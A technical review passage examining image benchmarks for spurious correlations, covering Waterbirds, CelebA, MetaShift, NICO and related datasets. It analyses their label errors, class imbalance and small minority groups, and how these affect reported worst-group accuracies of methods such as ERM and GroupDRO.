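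The line between land and water backgrounds can also be unclear. Places categorizes whole scenes, so a photograph labeled as a natural lake may show mostly the trees on its shore. A landbird pasted in front of those trees would count as a landbird on water, even though it is mostly surrounded by forest. Such errors would weaken the contrast between the groups, but neither Sagawa and colleagues nor Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured how common they are.

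### Cut-out edges and implausible scale

Sagawa and colleagues don't describe adjusting the birds to fit their new scenes, so a small songbird can have a hard outline or appear as large as a tree. But they cut out and pasted every bird, so these defects occur in all four combinations of bird type and background. The defects alone therefore can't explain why a network does well on waterbirds on water and badly on waterbirds on land.

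A visible outline around the pasted bird might make it easier to find, so a model might rely on the background less than it would in a real photograph. A mask that is slightly too wide would leave a rim of the original surroundings, and a rim of water around a swimming bird would help identify it as a waterbird on any new background. Both effects would make Waterbirds easier than the problem it imitates.

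The defects are a greater concern for models that have never trained on such images. *SpurLens* (2025) asks multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether an image contains a waterbird. It notes that these models may make mistakes because the composites look unnatural rather than because of a spurious correlation. All the models it tested still showed a significant gap linked to the background, which *SpurLens* interprets as reliance on spurious cues. Separating the two causes would require comparing pasted birds with the same birds in unedited photographs.

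### Unequal classes

Waterbirds on land are rare for two reasons: their background is unusual for their class, and their class is the smaller one. Both reasons push a network towards the answer "landbird". If the classes were the same size, a land background would favour "landbird" by 19 to 1 and a water background would favour "waterbird" by the same odds. But the training set has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and this multiplies the first ratio and divides the second:

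| Background | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Odds for the usual class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3,498 | 56 | 62 to 1 |
| Water | 184 | 1,057 | 5.7 to 1 |

When a picture is unclear, the odds against the correct class are therefore much higher for a waterbird on land than for a landbird on water. Even if the background carried no information, the network would still expect landbirds more often, so part of the low accuracy on waterbirds on land would remain. Giving the two classes equal weight in training should raise worst-group accuracy, even though it leaves the correlation between class and background unchanged. A method that does well on Waterbirds may be correcting for class imbalance as much as for the background shortcut.

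### Only 56 images in the smallest group

The Waterbirds training set has about 24 images of each of CUB's 200 species, and only 5% of the waterbirds are on land. A waterbird species therefore appears on land about once on average, and some species probably never do. A network could fail on a puffin in a forest because it relies on the forest, or because the training set has too few puffins outside water for it to learn which parts of the picture belong to the bird.

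The good result from balanced sampling suggests that the 56 images contain enough information for a model to do much better than one trained with ERM, although balanced sampling also corrects for class size. But the result depends on which 56 images the random draw selected. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.9 points for ERM's 63.7% and 1.1 points for GroupDRO's 91.4%. These standard deviations cover only the uncertainty from the finite test set, not how much the scores would vary with a different 56 training images. Sagawa and colleagues released scripts for generating the dataset with other backgrounds and group sizes, so researchers could measure that variation by building several versions with the same settings.

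### Corrected and rebuilt versions

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues published a corrected version of the dataset, which the *Masktune* GitHub page offers in place of the original. They relabelled the landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds and removed images with extra birds in the background, but did not report how many images either correction affected. They used this version to compare ERM and GroupDRO with their own method, MaskTune, which needs no group labels. MaskTune takes a network trained with ERM, hides the parts of each training image that the network relied on most, and trains the network for one more pass on the masked images.

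| Method | Original dataset, worst group | Corrected dataset, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 80.8% |
| MaskTune | – | 86.4% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 89.3% |

The first column shows the results of the wider search by Sagawa and colleagues. GroupDRO still leads ERM after the corrections, but by 8.5 points instead of 27.7. Its lead over MaskTune is too small to show which method is better, because the reported variation is 3.1 points for GroupDRO and 1.9 for MaskTune.

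Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attribute ERM's improvement to the corrections, comparing their 80.8% with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues first reported. But they didn't train the same network on both versions of the dataset, so differences in training may account for some of the improvement. This effect could be large, since ERM's score on the original images ranged from 6.7% to 63.7% depending on the settings. The corrections alone also don't easily explain why GroupDRO scored slightly lower on the cleaner data.

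Correcting the test labels of the three suspected species could explain only a small part of the improvement. Suppose a network is right on 60% of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land and is marked wrong on all 43 images from these species. Moving those 43 to the landbirds would raise its score to about 64%. The rest of the increase to 80.8% would have to come from the cleaner training labels, the removal of images with extra birds or different training settings. Training the same models on both versions, applying one correction at a time, would separate these causes.

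Three methods are also too few to show whether the corrections change the ranking more generally. Garg and colleagues list worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, taken from previous papers, for five earlier methods. The scores range from 86.7% to 92.1%, and this spread of 5.4 points is smaller than the estimated share of wrong labels in the waterbird groups. The order of these methods could change on a corrected dataset, though all of them would probably still beat ERM.

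The original labels are still in use. *SAGE* and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* both list 4,795 training images, the same number as Sagawa and colleagues, so they probably did not use the corrected dataset, from which images had been removed. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, records each bird's CUB species, class and background. Users can therefore find and relabel the three suspected species, but they would still have to look for extra birds by eye.

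In their rebuilt version, WATERBIRD-EDIT, Wang and colleagues kept the birds in their original photographs instead of pasting them, and used a vision-language model to label each background as land or water. Unlike the original, this version was made to study editing methods, which correct individual answers of an already trained multimodal model. Wang and colleagues collected 500 photographs on which the model named the wrong habitat, corrected these answers one after another, and then tested the model on other photographs of the same species.

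| Editing method | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 60.9% | 80.6% | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| LiveEdit | 84.3% | 84.9% | 67.7% | 96.2% |
| VICE | 88.7% | 94.6% | 96.2% | 93.7% |

LiveEdit, which changes the model's internal activations, is much less accurate on landbirds when they are on water, as expected. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, does worst on waterbirds on water, where the background supports the right answer. Wang and colleagues treat both gaps as sensitivity to the background, but the second is the opposite of what the usual shortcut would produce. In unedited photographs, a bird on water may also be further away or partly submerged, and either could make it harder to recognise. Images made without pasting look natural, but researchers can't be sure that only the background differs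 between groups.

Wang and colleagues checked this by masking the background and leaving only the bird. Overall accuracy rose from 83.8% to 92.4% for LiveEdit, but only from 85.2% to 87.8% for fine-tuning. It fell from 93.4% to 89.0% for their own method, VICE, which leaves the model unchanged and adds stored corrections to the prompt. The background therefore seems to explain much of LiveEdit's difficulty and less of fine-tuning's. If the habitat table does repeat the errors of Waterbirds, some of the "corrected" answers in this test are wrong.

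### The same technique with more classes

COCO-on-Places extends the technique beyond birds. Its images show objects pasted onto scenes from Places. The objects are cut out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. In training, each class of object usually appears against a particular kind of scene, and the test images break this pairing.

Having more classes makes the errors more informative. In Waterbirds, a wrong answer is always the other class, so it could come from the background or from a bird that is hard to recognise. With many classes, researchers can check whether the wrong answer is the class that usually appears with that scene, as Hidayat did with digits. The disadvantage is that ten classes and ten kinds of scene would give 100 groups, 90 of them minority groups, and the lowest group accuracy can be low by chance if each group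 has few test images. Average accuracy over all images with mismatched scenes is then more stable, but it can hide a class on which the model fails completely.

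## Hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs

The hard outlines and oversized songbirds in Waterbirds come from pasting birds onto new backgrounds. CelebA's photographs are unedited, so they don't have these defects, but researchers have to accept the group sizes they find and rely on the labels being accurate.

### From describing faces to testing for shortcuts

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA for training and testing networks that describe faces, which is useful for identifying people and searching image collections. The dataset contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, all taken from the internet (MMLAB, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*). Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling", "wearing hat" and "pointy nose".

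Sagawa and colleagues turned CelebA into a shortcut benchmark by using two of its labels, "Blond_Hair" as the class and "Male" as the spurious attribute. They kept the official training, validation and test split. They call the two classes "blond" and "dark", but "dark" covers everyone without the blond label, including bald people and people with red or grey hair.

### A one-sided correlation

Garg and colleagues list the size of each training group:

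| Group | Training images | Share of hair class |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 52% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 48% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 94% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 6% |

Almost all blond people in CelebA are women, but non-blond hair is a weak predictor of gender. CelebA therefore has only one minority group, blond men, whereas Waterbirds has two. Non-blond women, who would correspond to the second minority group, are the largest group in CelebA.

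Gender alone is also a poor decision rule. Calling every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, while calling everyone non-blond would be right on 85%. In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. Gender helps a network in CelebA only in combination with the hair, by changing how much evidence it needs to predict "blond". There are 3.1 non-blond images for every blond one among women, and 48 among men, so a network could reasonably classify the same light brown hair in dim light as blond on a woman and non-blond on a man.

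Part of this tilt comes from class size, since non-blond images outnumber blond ones by 5.7 to 1. Balancing the classes would weaken the shortcut for men but not remove it. Male faces would still be 8.4 times as likely to be non-blond as blond, while female faces would be only 1.8 times as likely to be blond as non-blond.

Garg and colleagues offer some direct evidence that networks use the face to classify hair colour. Their classifier learns from the mistakes of an earlier training stage to send each image to an "easy" or a "hard" branch, and 73.3% of the blond men went to the hard branch for blond hair. Heat maps of five randomly chosen photographs per branch showed that the regions that mattered most were the eyes, cheeks and mouth in the easy branch and the hair in the hard branch. Garg and colleagues interpret the face as a stand-in for gender, although reliance on make-up would produce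 similar heat maps.

### Original results

Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network as on Waterbirds, with the same restrictions. The table gives test accuracies.

| Training | ERM average | ERM worst group | GroupDRO average | GroupDRO worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until nearly every training image is correct | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
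| One pass | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Wider search | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

When the network fitted the training data almost perfectly, GroupDRO had no advantage over ERM. With either restriction, it more than doubled ERM's worst-group accuracy. The extra term for small groups added only 1.1 points here, compared with 5.9 on Waterbirds, because the gap between training and test accuracy varied less between groups.

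ERM's worst-group accuracy is lower on CelebA than on Waterbirds (47.8% against 63.7% in the wider search), even though CelebA's worst group has about 25 times as many training images and the correlation is weaker. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. One possible reason is that hair colour is a matter of degree, so more images are unclear and the network predicts the usual hair colour for men. Bell and colleagues estimate how much harder the spurious correlation makes each benchmark by comparing ERM with a network trained with more weight on small groups. CelebA has the highest value of the benchmarks they tested, but the reweighting also corrects for unequal class sizes, so their measure may include some of the difficulty caused by class imbalance.

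The scores are also uncertain because the rare test group is small, and Sagawa and colleagues could not enlarge it as they had with Waterbirds. The standard deviations they report imply that the test set has only about 180 blond men, so one photograph changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. GroupDRO's lead over balanced sampling, 88.9% against 83.3%, amounts to about ten photographs.

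These 180 photographs aren't independent of one another either. The test set contains 1,000 people, according to *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018), and CelebA has about 20 photographs per person. The 180 may therefore show only a few dozen men, and a network that fails on one picture of a man may well fail on the others. The reported standard deviations (2.3 points for GroupDRO and 3.7 for ERM) are calculated as if each photograph were a separate draw, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

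### Audits of the labels

Liu and colleagues say only that "a professional labeling company" produced the labels, as Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. Wu and colleagues checked them in three ways:

1. Two people independently labelled 1,000 random images, seeing only the cropped face. This measures how clearly each attribute is defined.
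2. A face recognition program and a manual check found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same picture of the same person, sometimes with different brightness or other edits. Both images in a pair should have the same labels.
3. For the 12 attributes on which the two people agreed at least 95% of the time, they labelled at least 500 images with each original value, settled their disagreements, and compared the result with CelebA's labels.

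| Check | Blond hair | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements between two people, out of 1,000 images | 101 | 23 |
| Contradictory labels, out of 5,068 duplicate pairs | 112 | 12 |
| Error rate among images labelled "true" | not audited | 4.2% |
| Error rate among images labelled "false" | not audited | 0.18% |

Blond hair, the attribute that defines the class, missed the 95% threshold and so has no measured error rate. The 101 disagreements are a large number, given that about 150 of 1,000 random CelebA images have the blond label. The labels differ in only 2.2% of the duplicate pairs, but most pairs show people who are clearly not blond. Of the 1,606 images with the blond label in these pairs, 7% have a duplicate without it. Some of these contradictions may be due to editing, because brightening a photo can make brown hair look blond.

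Errors also tend to be more common among positive labels. For *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had three people check labels from CelebA and two other face datasets. According to Wu and colleagues, the CelebA check covered 50 positive and 50 negative images per attribute, and most of the wrong labels were among the positives. Wu and colleagues' own audit found the same for most attributes. For "bald", for example, 43.4% of the positive labels were wrong but only 0.41% of the negative ones. Blond men are the only group in the benchmark for which both labels are positive.

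Estimates for the whole collection are less informative about this group. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand (2022) estimate that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. With 40 labels per image, an error rate of 1% per label would produce that figure if the errors were independent. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2023) searched for labels that conflicted with a trained classifier's predictions, and estimated that more than 30,000 images, or about 15%, are wrongly tagged. Lingenfelter and colleagues conclude that CelebA may not be suitable as a general benchmark for imbalanced classification. Recognising blond men is an extreme case of imbalance, since only 2% of the men have the blond label.

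### How errors distort the smallest group

An error rate that hardly matters in a large group can fill a small one with wrong images. Suppose a large group has $N$ images, and a share $e$ of them ends up in a small group by mistake. If the small group has $n$ images in total, the share of wrong ones is

$$w = \frac{eN}{n}$$

The training set has about 48 men labelled non-blond for every man labelled blond. If 0.1% of the non-blond men were mislabelled as blond, they would make up about 5% of the men labelled blond. At an error rate of 1%, they would make up almost half.

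If the blond label is the wrong one in half of the contradictory duplicate pairs, roughly 0.7% of non-blond images are wrongly labelled blond. At that rate, about 440 of the men labelled blond, nearly a third, would not be blond. The rate for men is probably lower, because these mistakes should be most common among people with fairly light hair, who are probably mostly women in CelebA.

Gender labelling mistakes add blond women to the group of blond men. If 4.2% of all images labelled "male" show women, and a quarter of those women are blond, the training set has about 700 blond women labelled as men, which is half of the group. The duplicates suggest a much lower figure, about 2%, because the labels disagreed on "male" in only 12 pairs. But duplicates reveal a mistake only if the labellers did not repeat it on the second copy. The auditors saw only cropped faces and may also have misjudged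 some. The share of mislabelled images among the blond men could therefore be anywhere from slight to very large, and only an audit of that group would determine it.

The two kinds of error affect the score differently. In this invented example, an ERM network correctly classifies 30% of blond men and a GroupDRO network correctly classifies 90%. Both correctly classify 90% of blond women. The ERM network misclassifies 1% of non-blond men as blond, and the GroupDRO network misclassifies 10%.

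| Images labelled "blond men" in the test set | ERM | GroupDRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are blond men | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| 20% are non-blond men | 24% | 74% | 50 points |
| 20% are blond women | 42% | 90% | 48 points |
| 20% are non-blond men and 20% blond women | 36% | 74% | 38 points |

Wrong hair labels lower the better network's score most, because its correct predictions of dark hair are counted as errors. Wrong gender labels raise the worse network's score, because a network that uses gender as a shortcut easily classifies blond women mislabelled as men. Both kinds of labelling error make GroupDRO's advantage look smaller than it is. Wrong hair labels can also change the ranking of two methods with similar scores, since a network that classifies more men as blond scores higher on the mislabelled images without being any better at recognising hair colour.

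GroupDRO's score of 88.9% limits how bad the hair labels in the test set can be. If far more than 11% of the "blond men" had plainly dark hair, a network that recognised dark hair could not score so high. Mislabelled borderline cases could still exceed 11%, because a network can learn from similar mistakes in the training set to call light brown hair blond. Methods that give more weight to the smallest group also give more weight to its labelling errors, as with the meadowlarks in Waterbirds. Balanced sampling draws each image of a blond man about 52 times as often as each image of a non-blond woman.

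Removing the mislabelled images would take relatively little work. The training, validation and test sets together contain roughly 1,700 images labelled as blond men, whereas Wu and colleagues reviewed 60,858 images by hand to correct a single attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open. Checking only these images would miss blond men who lack the blond label. The check would also need a rule for hair hidden under a hat. Wu and colleagues handled mouths hidden behind microphones by adding a third value, "information not visible".

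### Other attributes and other faces

The 40 labels allow many other pairs of class and spurious attribute, and the code that Sagawa and colleagues released lets users choose a different spurious attribute. Some labels are too unreliable to use. The two people in the study by Wu and colleagues disagreed about high cheekbones, pointy noses and oval faces on nearly half of the images, so groups based on these attributes would be close to random. They disagreed about eyeglasses on only 3 images out of 1,000, and about hats on 14. Heavy make-up is closely linked to gender, but they disagreed about it on 181 images, and men with heavy make-up are probably so rare that mislabelled images could make up most of that group.

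Many of the attributes also overlap, as *DDB* noted about gender and hair length. Sagawa and colleagues replaced "Male" with "Wearing Lipstick" in GroupDRO's training data and added four attributes meant as distractions: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. These five attributes and hair colour define 64 groups. GroupDRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. GroupDRO can therefore help users who can't label the exact attribute, but a high score on blond men does not show which of several related cues the network has stopped using.

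Other benchmarks use FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits from Flickr, with age as the class and gender as the spurious attribute. Their builders select training images so that almost all the young people are women and almost all the older people are men, then also test on young men and older women. The photographs are unedited, as in CelebA, but selecting them lets the builders set the strength of the correlation and skew both classes equally. As a result, gender alone predicts the class well in training, unlike in CelebA.

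This control makes the correlation less realistic, because few real collections of portraits would have almost no young men. FFHQ also came without labels for age or gender, so builders have to add them, and age is hard to judge from a photograph. In CelebA, the two people disagreed about whether someone was "young" on 169 of 1,000 images. Builders can reduce this problem by leaving out people of intermediate age, but that makes the task easier than recognising age in an ordinary collection.

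### The objection to the gender label

Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark. Its "Male" label is binary and records the judgement of an outside annotator, and they believe linking it to hair colour reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. Their objection is ethical, and CelebA passes their technical tests: ERM does much worse on some groups than on others, methods get clearly different scores, and the results agree best with those of similar benchmarks.

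In the audit, two people looking at the same cropped faces disagreed about gender on 2.3% of them, so the label does not fit everyone even as a record of appearance.

The main argument for keeping CelebA is that it can test for unfairness to demographic groups, which Waterbirds can't. Sagawa and colleagues included it because networks can learn spurious associations with demographic information such as gender and ethnicity, and because failures on rare groups can be unfair to the people in them. A defender could add that a network has access only to a person's appearance, so perceived gender is the right label for measuring this shortcut, provided nobody treats it as the person's identity. This answers the complaint about accuracy better than the one about harm, because a benchmark that hundreds of researchers reuse can still make a binary label seem natural.

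Researchers also use CelebA because they can compare their results with earlier ones. Garg and colleagues take most of their comparison scores on CelebA from earlier papers, which they could not do with a new dataset. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) also uses CelebA, to test whether a program can recognise images that belong to none of its classes. These benefits discourage any single team from switching, but the field as a whole need not stay with CelebA. Bell and colleagues' results suggest that other data could serve some of the same purposes, since the method that did best on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, scored within half a point of the best method on CelebA.

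## Real photographs sorted by context and metadata

CelebA's labels describe the face itself, but other collections record what surrounds an object or where its picture came from, such as the furniture next to a cat or the hospital that prepared a tissue slide. This lets researchers create a distribution shift between training and test sets by choosing which unedited photographs go into each. The coverage of the records and the number of photographs showing unusual combinations limit which shifts they can create.

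### From object labels to subsets

Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, started from Visual Genome, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have recorded the visible objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Such a record is known as a scene graph. Liang and Zou used a cleaned version with 113,018 photographs and treated the recorded objects and attributes as tags. For each class, they proceeded in four steps:

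1. They took all photographs of the class, for example cats, and made a subset for every other tag, such as "cat with sofa" or "cat with sink". They dropped subsets below a minimum size, such as 25 photographs.
2. They linked subsets that share photographs, because a picture of a cat with a sink often shows a faucet too.
3. They computed a distance between every two subsets from the pattern of links.
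4. They chose some subsets for training and others for testing, then removed from the training set any photograph that was also in the test set.

The strength of a link between subsets $X$ and $Y$ is the share of the smaller subset that also belongs to the larger one:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

If 40 cat photographs show a sink, 25 show a faucet and 20 show both, the overlap is 20/25, or 0.8. Liang and Zou deleted links weaker than a threshold such as 0.1. They then gave each subset a position $X_i$ that minimises

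$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \left\| X_i - X_j \right\|^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between subsets $i$ and $j$. Strongly linked subsets end up close together, and additional constraints prevent all of them from landing on the same point. The distance $d$ between two subsets is the straight-line distance between their positions.

The result is 12,868 subsets of 410 classes, with an average of about 200 photographs per subset. The distances come entirely from the tags, so two contexts that look alike can be far apart if they rarely occur in the same photograph.

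### Accuracy at increasing distance

Liang and Zou used the distances to make a cat-or-dog task harder in steps, changing only the training dogs. The training cats are always with sofas or beds, and the test set is always the same 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. The table shows how many of the test dogs a network trained with ERM recognised.

| Training dogs | Distance to test dogs | Accuracy |
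|---|---|---|
| With cabinets or beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| With bags or boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| With benches or bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| With boats or surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

Besides distance, the rows differ in how well furniture predicts the animal. In the first row, both cats and dogs appear with furniture, so it does little to distinguish them. In the last row, only the cats do, and a network that takes furniture as a sign of a cat will misclassify a dog next to a shelf. This would explain why accuracy falls far below the 50% expected from guessing. But the test set contains no cats, so a network that merely favored the answer "cat" would also score badly, and one that always answered "dog" would score 100%. The later version of the task removes this ambiguity by testing both animals with shelves.

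The other three tasks follow the same design, with one class in the test set. Liang and Zou compared ERM with IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL and CDANN. The last two train a network to produce features with similar distributions in every training environment.

| Test photographs | Smallest distance: ERM | Smallest distance: best other | Largest distance: ERM | Largest distance: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
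| 129 dogs with shelves | 84.4% | 83.7% | 24.0% | 34.1% (IRM) |
| 161 trucks with aeroplanes | 95.0% | 94.4% | 60.9% | 66.5% (GroupDRO) |
| 140 horses with barns | 96.4% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 77.9% (CDANN) |
| 375 cups with coffee | 88.8% | 88.3% | 27.6% | 40.4% (IRM) |

Liang and Zou conclude that ERM does best under moderate shifts and that no method wins consistently under large ones. The first conclusion rests on very few images, since ERM's lead at the smallest distance is only one to three photographs in each task. At the largest distance, the leads over ERM are bigger, from 7 to 48 photographs, but the best method may vary partly by luck. All the methods also ran with default hyperparameters.

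The distances are not comparable between tasks either. At a distance of about 1.44, ERM recognised 72.9% of the horses but only 24.0% of the dogs. Each class has its own graph, and the distance leaves out the other class, even though the cats' contexts determine whether furniture can be a shortcut.

### Indoor cats and outdoor dogs

A second experiment is closer to Waterbirds. Liang and Zou used Visual Genome's "indoor" and "outdoor" tags to assemble 1,700 training photographs in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs make up 12%, 6% or 1% of the set, so the correlation strength is 88%, 94% or 99%. The balanced test set has 576 photographs. The table shows worst-group accuracy for each minority share.

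| Method | 12% | 6% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| IRM | 72.9% | 71.5% | 52.8% |
| GroupDRO | 70.1% | 71.5% | 57.6% |
| CORAL | 66.7% | 69.4% | 59.7% |
| CDANN | 75.0% | 70.1% | 62.5% |

Halving the minority share from 12% to 6% hardly affected ERM. Its large drop came at 1%, where only 17 training photographs went against the correlation. Liang and Zou say that the other methods typically beat ERM on this measure, but they beat it in only seven of the twelve comparisons. With about 144 test photographs per group, CDANN's lead at 1% is a difference of nine photographs.

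Liang and Zou also looked for the shortcut during training. After each update of a network, they recorded how its loss changed on various subsets of cat and dog photographs, then used a regression to attribute the changes to the subsets in the training batch. Training on indoor cats made the network worse on indoor dogs, and training on indoor dogs made it worse on indoor cats, as one would expect if it used the setting to tell the animals apart.

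An unfamiliar context did not always cause failure. When Liang and Zou left cats with faucets and dogs with frisbees out of the training data, the network still classified 98.1% and 96.6% of them correctly. Some held-out subsets are therefore too easy to reveal much about a method.

### Contexts gathered by search query

Visual Genome contains only the combinations that its photographs happen to show. To build NICO, He, Shen and Cui (2019, *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*) searched for the combinations they wanted. They chose 10 animals and 9 vehicles, found the tags that often accompany each in a large photograph collection, and selected contexts from these tags by hand. They then searched Google and Bing for a class together with a context, and kept the highly ranked pictures that matched both. NICO has 188 contexts, nine or ten per class, and nearly 25,000 images.

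He and colleagues describe four ways to divide the images:

- *Minimum bias* ignores the contexts and splits each class at random.
- *Proportional bias* keeps every context in both sets but changes their shares.
- *Compositional bias* leaves some test contexts out of training.
- *Adversarial bias* tests a class in contexts that only other classes had in training.

In the proportional bias setting, one context per class is dominant in training, with five times as many images as the other contexts have on average. In a class with ten contexts, the dominant one therefore supplies only 5/14, or 36%, of the images. This is a weaker correlation than in Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds have the matching background.

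The effect was correspondingly modest. A small network trained on the ten animals scored 43.2% when the dominant context was also four times as common as the others at test, and 37.2% when it was a fifth as common. In another experiment, He and colleagues tested vehicles only in contexts the network had not seen. Accuracy fell from 37.1% to 33.7% when the dominant context was five times the size of the others in training instead of equal to them. Accuracy had been 63.0% on a random split of the vehicles, though probably with more training images. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from unfamiliar contexts rather than the correlation.

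To measure the shift for a class $C$, He and colleagues compare the average features of its training and test images:

$$\text{NI}(C) = \left\| \frac{\overline{g(X^C_{\text{train}})} - \overline{g(X^C_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma\left(g(X^C)\right)} \right\|_2$$

Here $g$ gives the 50 numbers that a network computes just before its decision, bars denote averages, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For vehicles, the index was 3.20 with a random split and reached 4.90 in the harshest experiment.

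He et al. attribute the high starting value to NICO's rich surroundings and unusual viewpoints. But a random split involves no real shift, and with classes of this size, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.5. The rest probably arises because the network has fitted its training images, so their features differ from those of any new image. The index is therefore more useful for comparing splits of NICO than for measuring shift in absolute terms.

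### Shared contexts in NICO++

Many of NICO's contexts occur with only some of its classes, which limits how researchers can recombine them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) built a larger collection, *NICO++*, with 80 classes and ten contexts common to all of them, such as grass, water, autumn and dim light. Each class also has ten contexts of its own. The team ran more than 32,000 queries, downloaded over a million images, and kept the 232,400 that two annotators both accepted.

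Two of their experiments help distinguish a spurious correlation from an unfamiliar context. In both, each class has two dominant contexts and twelve minor ones with 50 images each in training, and is tested in different contexts. In the "random" version, a context that is dominant for one class in training can appear with another class at test, so a model that relies on that context can misclassify the image. In the "compositional" version, the dominant contexts never appear at test.

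| Training | Random | Compositional |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.2% | 78.0% |
| Best method | 77.4% (StableNet) | 79.6% (EoA) |
| On images from the test contexts | 84.6% | 86.2% |

The last row gives an estimate of the network's performance without distribution shift. ERM scores 10.4 points below this estimate in the random version and 8.2 points below it in the compositional version. The possible spurious correlation may therefore account for only about two points, although the two versions also differ in their test contexts. As in NICO, the correlation is fairly weak. If each dominant context has 200 images, the two together supply 40% of the training images for a class. The methods that do best on NICO++ could therefore differ from those that do best on Waterbirds.

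### Few-shot learning with MetaCoCo

*MetaCoCo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of labelling to few-shot classification, in which a network has to recognise new classes from a handful of examples. Every image has a class, such as "dog", and a context, such as "autumn", "snow" or "rock". The dataset has 175,637 images of 100 classes in 155 contexts. Researchers train a network on 64 of the classes, tune it on another 16 and test it on the remaining 20. The test can show a new class in a familiar context, such as cats in autumn after training on dogs in autumn. It can't reverse the correlation for a class that the network already knows, because all the test classes are new.

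The MetaCoCo team used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, to show that their dataset contains more spurious correlation than other few-shot benchmarks. The average match between a picture and its class name was 0.142, the lowest of the 18 datasets compared. They argue that the context weakens the link between the picture and the class. But small objects, hidden objects or wrong labels would also lower this score, and it doesn't measure how contexts are distributed over classes. If every class appeared equally often in every context, class and context would not be correlated, but each photograph would still get the same score.

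Zohrabi and colleagues later introduced Animals MetaCoCo for tests with images from unknown classes. In their example, the known classes are dogs on grass, foxes in autumn and wolves in snow. A cat on grass is hard to reject as unknown because it shares its background with the dogs.

### Camera, hospital, region and year

In Terra Incognita and the WILDS image datasets, the metadata record how the images were collected. Nobody searched for a particular background or decided which attribute should predict the class.

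| Dataset | Task | Metadata that separate training from test |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Name the animal | Location of the camera trap |
| iWildCam | Name the animal | Location of the camera trap |
| Camelyon17 | Tell tumour from normal tissue | Hospital |
| FMoW | Classify buildings and land use in satellite images | Year, with regions compared separately |

Terra Incognita is a collection of camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues, and DomainBed's version uses four locations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common split in which a network trains on locations 38, 43 and 100 and is tested on 6,122 photographs from location 46. Camelyon17, from WILDS, has slides from five hospitals, and the split used in the same paper leaves two of them out of training.

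These shifts are realistic because users encounter them. A hospital that buys a tumour classifier will usually not have supplied any of the training slides. But the split does not guarantee that any particular spurious attribute predicts the class in training and misleads the classifier at test time. A network may associate bobcats with a certain rock, but if that rock is visible only at the training locations, it can't mislead the network at a new one. The new background is only unfamiliar, and results on Hidayat's digits show that methods can respond quite differently to unfamiliar and reassigned backgrounds.

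Attributes that occur at every location, such as daylight, can still mislead models. Salaudeen and colleagues found subsets of the photographs from location 46 on which models with higher accuracy at the training locations did worse. Unlike CounterAnimal's division by surroundings, the metadata don't identify such attributes in advance.

Several attributes also change together from one source to another. Hospitals may differ in their patients as well as in how they prepare slides. Satellite images from a later year can show new buildings and may come from a different sensor. A drop in accuracy shows that the network is not ready for the new source, but not which attribute caused the drop. Researchers also can't adjust the strength of the shift. In *NICO++*, Zhang and colleagues list this as a drawback of iWildCam.

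### Gaps and overlaps in the context labels

Annotators may not tag every object in a photograph, so a missing tag does not prove that the object was absent. A photograph in the group "dog with bench", for example, may also show a shelf that nobody listed. Liang and Zou reply that such noise makes the tasks more realistic, because the photographs in a real collection rarely share a single context. A set of dog photographs is more likely to be 80% indoors than 100%.

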